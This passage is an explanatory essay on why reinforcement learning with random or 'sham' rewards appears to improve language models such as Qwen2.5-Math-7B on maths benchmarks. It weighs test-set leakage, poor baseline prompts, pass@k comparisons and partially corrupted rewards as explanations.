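In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026), Yan, Li and colleagues looked for signs of recall inside the network. They measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a text is less predictable to the model. As sham training went on, Qwen's perplexity fell on the answers to MATH-500 but rose on the full text, including the questions. In Llama, both rose. They also copied internal activity from the trained Qwen into the base model, one layer at a time, and traced the recall to layers 18 to 20. They could raise or lower the model's performance on leaked problems by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in those layers.

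This is good evidence that recall contributes to the gain, but they counted a question as leaked if Qwen got it wrong before sham training and right afterwards, which would also include questions where the training had only fixed the format or a careless habit. MinervaMath, another of their test sets, also showed one of the largest changes in score, yet Qwen could complete only one of its 272 problems (0.37%) in Wu and colleagues' test. MinervaMath therefore doesn't fit the leak explanation well, although a model can remember an answer without remembering the wording of the question.

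### How much did the prompt cost?

A simpler possibility is that the base model's score understated its ability. Developers often wrap a question in a *template*, a fixed layout that marks which text is the user's and which is the model's. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official template made its base models considerably worse at MATH-500, presumably because those models hadn't been trained on conversations. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had without the template.

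Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven papers on reinforcement learning, including the one on sham rewards, and found that most had reported starting scores well below those in official releases or standardised tests. In several cases the trained model did worse than its base model did when properly tested. A summary of the dispute, Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, gives the disputed starting score as 64.3% rather than 49.4%. The two starting points give quite different gains:

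| Starting score | Gain with random rewards | Gain with correct rewards | Random as a share of correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.4% | 21.4 | 29.1 | 74% |
| 64.3% | 6.5 | 14.2 | 46% |

The 7.7-point difference between the two rewards is the same in both rows, because it compares two trained networks. This is a major advantage of a sham control over a before-and-after comparison.

The higher starting score may make the gains look too small, however, if better prompts would also have helped the trained models. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the team behind the sham-reward experiments, reports that even an irrelevant prompt raised the base model's score by 19.4 points over the default one. Shao and colleagues describe the prompt as placeholder text of the kind designers use to fill a page. It raised the score nearly as much as training with the coin-toss reward did, though it changed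 no weights.

### The same rewards for different learners

Chen and colleagues propose that what matters is how good the model already is at the training questions. Suppose it gives *G* answers to a question and *n* of them are right. A perfect reward would give the right answers a total lead (their rewards minus the group's average) of

*n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*

Random rewards spread this lead across right and wrong answers. With 16 answers, the expected reduction in the lead is 4 if 8 are right and 1.75 if 14 are right, so a strong model loses less, and its training should be steadier.

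This can't explain why accuracy rises. The expected loss equals the entire lead, so random rewards give right answers no advantage on average, however strong the model is. The formula also gives the same loss for 2 right answers as for 14. Chen and colleagues distinguish these cases with a theorem showing that when most answers are right, more of the loss comes from failing to reward right answers than from rewarding wrong ones, but the average advantage is still zero.

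Their experiments do suggest that a model's strength matters. When they trained models on past AIME problems with random rewards, two strong ones, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, improved early on, while the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated without improving much. The Llama model also improved on MATH-500, but leaked test data could explain that gain, because there are signs that both its base model and the model it was distilled from were trained on that test.

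Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided the leak by using newly generated word problems. They also tested whether the quality of a model's own answers is what matters. They took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of ordinary pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into *mid-training*, the next stage, which uses more carefully chosen text. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, and ran each combination 16 times.

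| Source of the stored answers | Average gain, earlier checkpoint | Average gain, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set of answers, so the gain must depend on something about the network as well as on the answers.

When each checkpoint trained on its own answers, correct rewards raised the earlier checkpoint's score from 2.5% to an average of 82%, while random rewards added only 4.3 points. Random rewards raised the later checkpoint's score by an average of 26.8 points, but only four of its eight runs reached a high score, between 59.0% and 77.5%. The effect of random rewards also varied widely across twelve checkpoints from mid-training, with average changes ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeding 10 points at only three checkpoints.

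Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards carry no information about which answers are right. Their argument is that if nothing in the training uses the answer key, replacing the correct key with any other can leave every sampled answer, reward and update unchanged.

But this applies only if nobody uses the answer key to choose among the finished networks. Another experiment replaced the text of each question with random tokens. The best of 32 runs reached 68.5% when the prompt still contained instructions to solve a maths problem, while no run exceeded 23% when the whole prompt was random. Picking the most accurate of 32 runs reintroduces up to 5 bits of information about the right answers. Both prompts had 32 runs, however, so the difference between them still suggests that the instructions alone bring out behaviour that random rewards can strengthen.

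A leak and a bad prompt can together account for much of the gain on MATH-500, but neither explains these OLMo results. Nobody has yet convincingly explained why the average over seeds rises at some checkpoints and falls at others. However, Chen and colleagues report that Oertell and colleagues (2025) found no consistent gain from random rewards and attributed the published gains to details of the algorithm and the tests.

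### Sixty-four attempts

The base model can also be a stronger rival than its usual score suggests, because that score allows it one attempt per question. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, called *pass@k*, is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If the base model solves a problem with probability *p* = 5% on each independent attempt, it has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in *k* = 64 attempts. A trained model that solves the same problem 80% of the time on its first attempt only matches the base model with about 32 attempts on this metric.

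In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models matched or overtook them when both had many. They concluded that reinforcement learning mainly made existing abilities more reliable.

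Training can reduce the number of problems a model can ever solve by making it more consistent in both its successes and its failures. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. On average, it solves 5 problems with one attempt at each problem and 96 with 64 attempts. If training makes it solve 70 of them every time and the other 30 never, it solves 70 however many attempts we allow.

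Results from Wu and colleagues, however, suggest that training can do more than make the base model's occasional successes more frequent, at least for long sums. Following Yue and colleagues, they treat pass@16 as a plausible ceiling for the base model. On newly generated arithmetic problems, training with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B above that ceiling, and training with random rewards didn't. A ceiling based on 16 attempts is rather low, though, since a problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a 15% chance of being solved at least once in 16 attempts and a 92% chance in 256.

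When *k* is very large, pass@k has the opposite fault, because it also rewards lucky guesses. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A fair comparison would give the random guesser the same number of attempts, or check the working as well as the answer.

The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable one also breaks down in long problems. Suppose a solution has 40 steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It finishes correctly about once in a trillion attempts, so no practical number of attempts would reveal the ability. If training raises its success at each step to 95%, it finishes correctly 13% of the time. For anyone who needs the solution, the model can now do something it couldn't do before, even if training only made old skills more reliable.

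Reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from. An algorithm such as GRPO can't reward an answer the model never gives. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) links reinforcement learning's success to whether the base model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability. Easier problems may supply those successes if the skills they reward also appear in harder ones.

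The right comparison depends on whether the model's user can reliably check its answers. A user with a checker, such as a program that verifies proofs, can let the base model try 64 times and keep whichever attempt works. Without a checker, one correct answer among 64 is of little use. A majority vote won't help either if the model gives the right answer 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time.

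### What a sham control can show

If a network trained on sham rewards does as well as one trained on correct rewards, then correct rewards weren't necessary for that score, but they may still have affected how the network reached it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote more code after training with random rewards, while with correct rewards it eventually wrote less and got better at ordinary language. Most of the gain would have come without information about correctness, but the network trained with that information seems to have improved partly in another way.

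The choice of sham reward also matters. A coin toss removes all the information from the reward but leaves the questions, instructions and algorithm unchanged. A reward for incorrect answers keeps some information, because many wrong answers are close to the right one and come from mostly sound reasoning. A reward that is always 0 removes too much, because it gives every answer an advantage of zero. The weights then never change, so we are again comparing the network with its base model.

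A more gradual test is to corrupt only some of the rewards. *Checking the Checkers* describes the remaining signal as

*J* = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of right answers rejected)

*J* is 1 for a perfect reward and 0 for a coin toss. If the information in the reward drives the gain, learning should slow as *J* falls and stop at 0. Lv and colleagues found roughly this, according to the survey. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 75.85% on MATH-500. When they flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, so that *J* was 0.2, the model still reached 72.02%. When they flipped 50%, so that *J* was 0, it learned nothing. This is strong evidence that the reward mattered in their experiment. But Shao and colleagues measured the same base model at 41.6% on the same test, so about half of the rise may have been recovery from a poor prompt or answer format.

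Sham rewards test only one stage of training. The abilities that random rewards bring out in Qwen probably came from pretraining. Shao and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining text contained many mathematical solutions with code. If so, its habit of writing Python could be an adaptation to the pretraining loss, even though the habit can spread without a reward for correct answers.

To test that, we would have to repeat the pretraining with those solutions removed, or with their steps shuffled so that the code no longer helped predict the answer. If the habit disappeared, we would have good reason to call it an adaptation to predicting that text. Mao and colleagues' checkpoints are only weak evidence about the role of the text, because the later checkpoint was trained on both different text and more of it.
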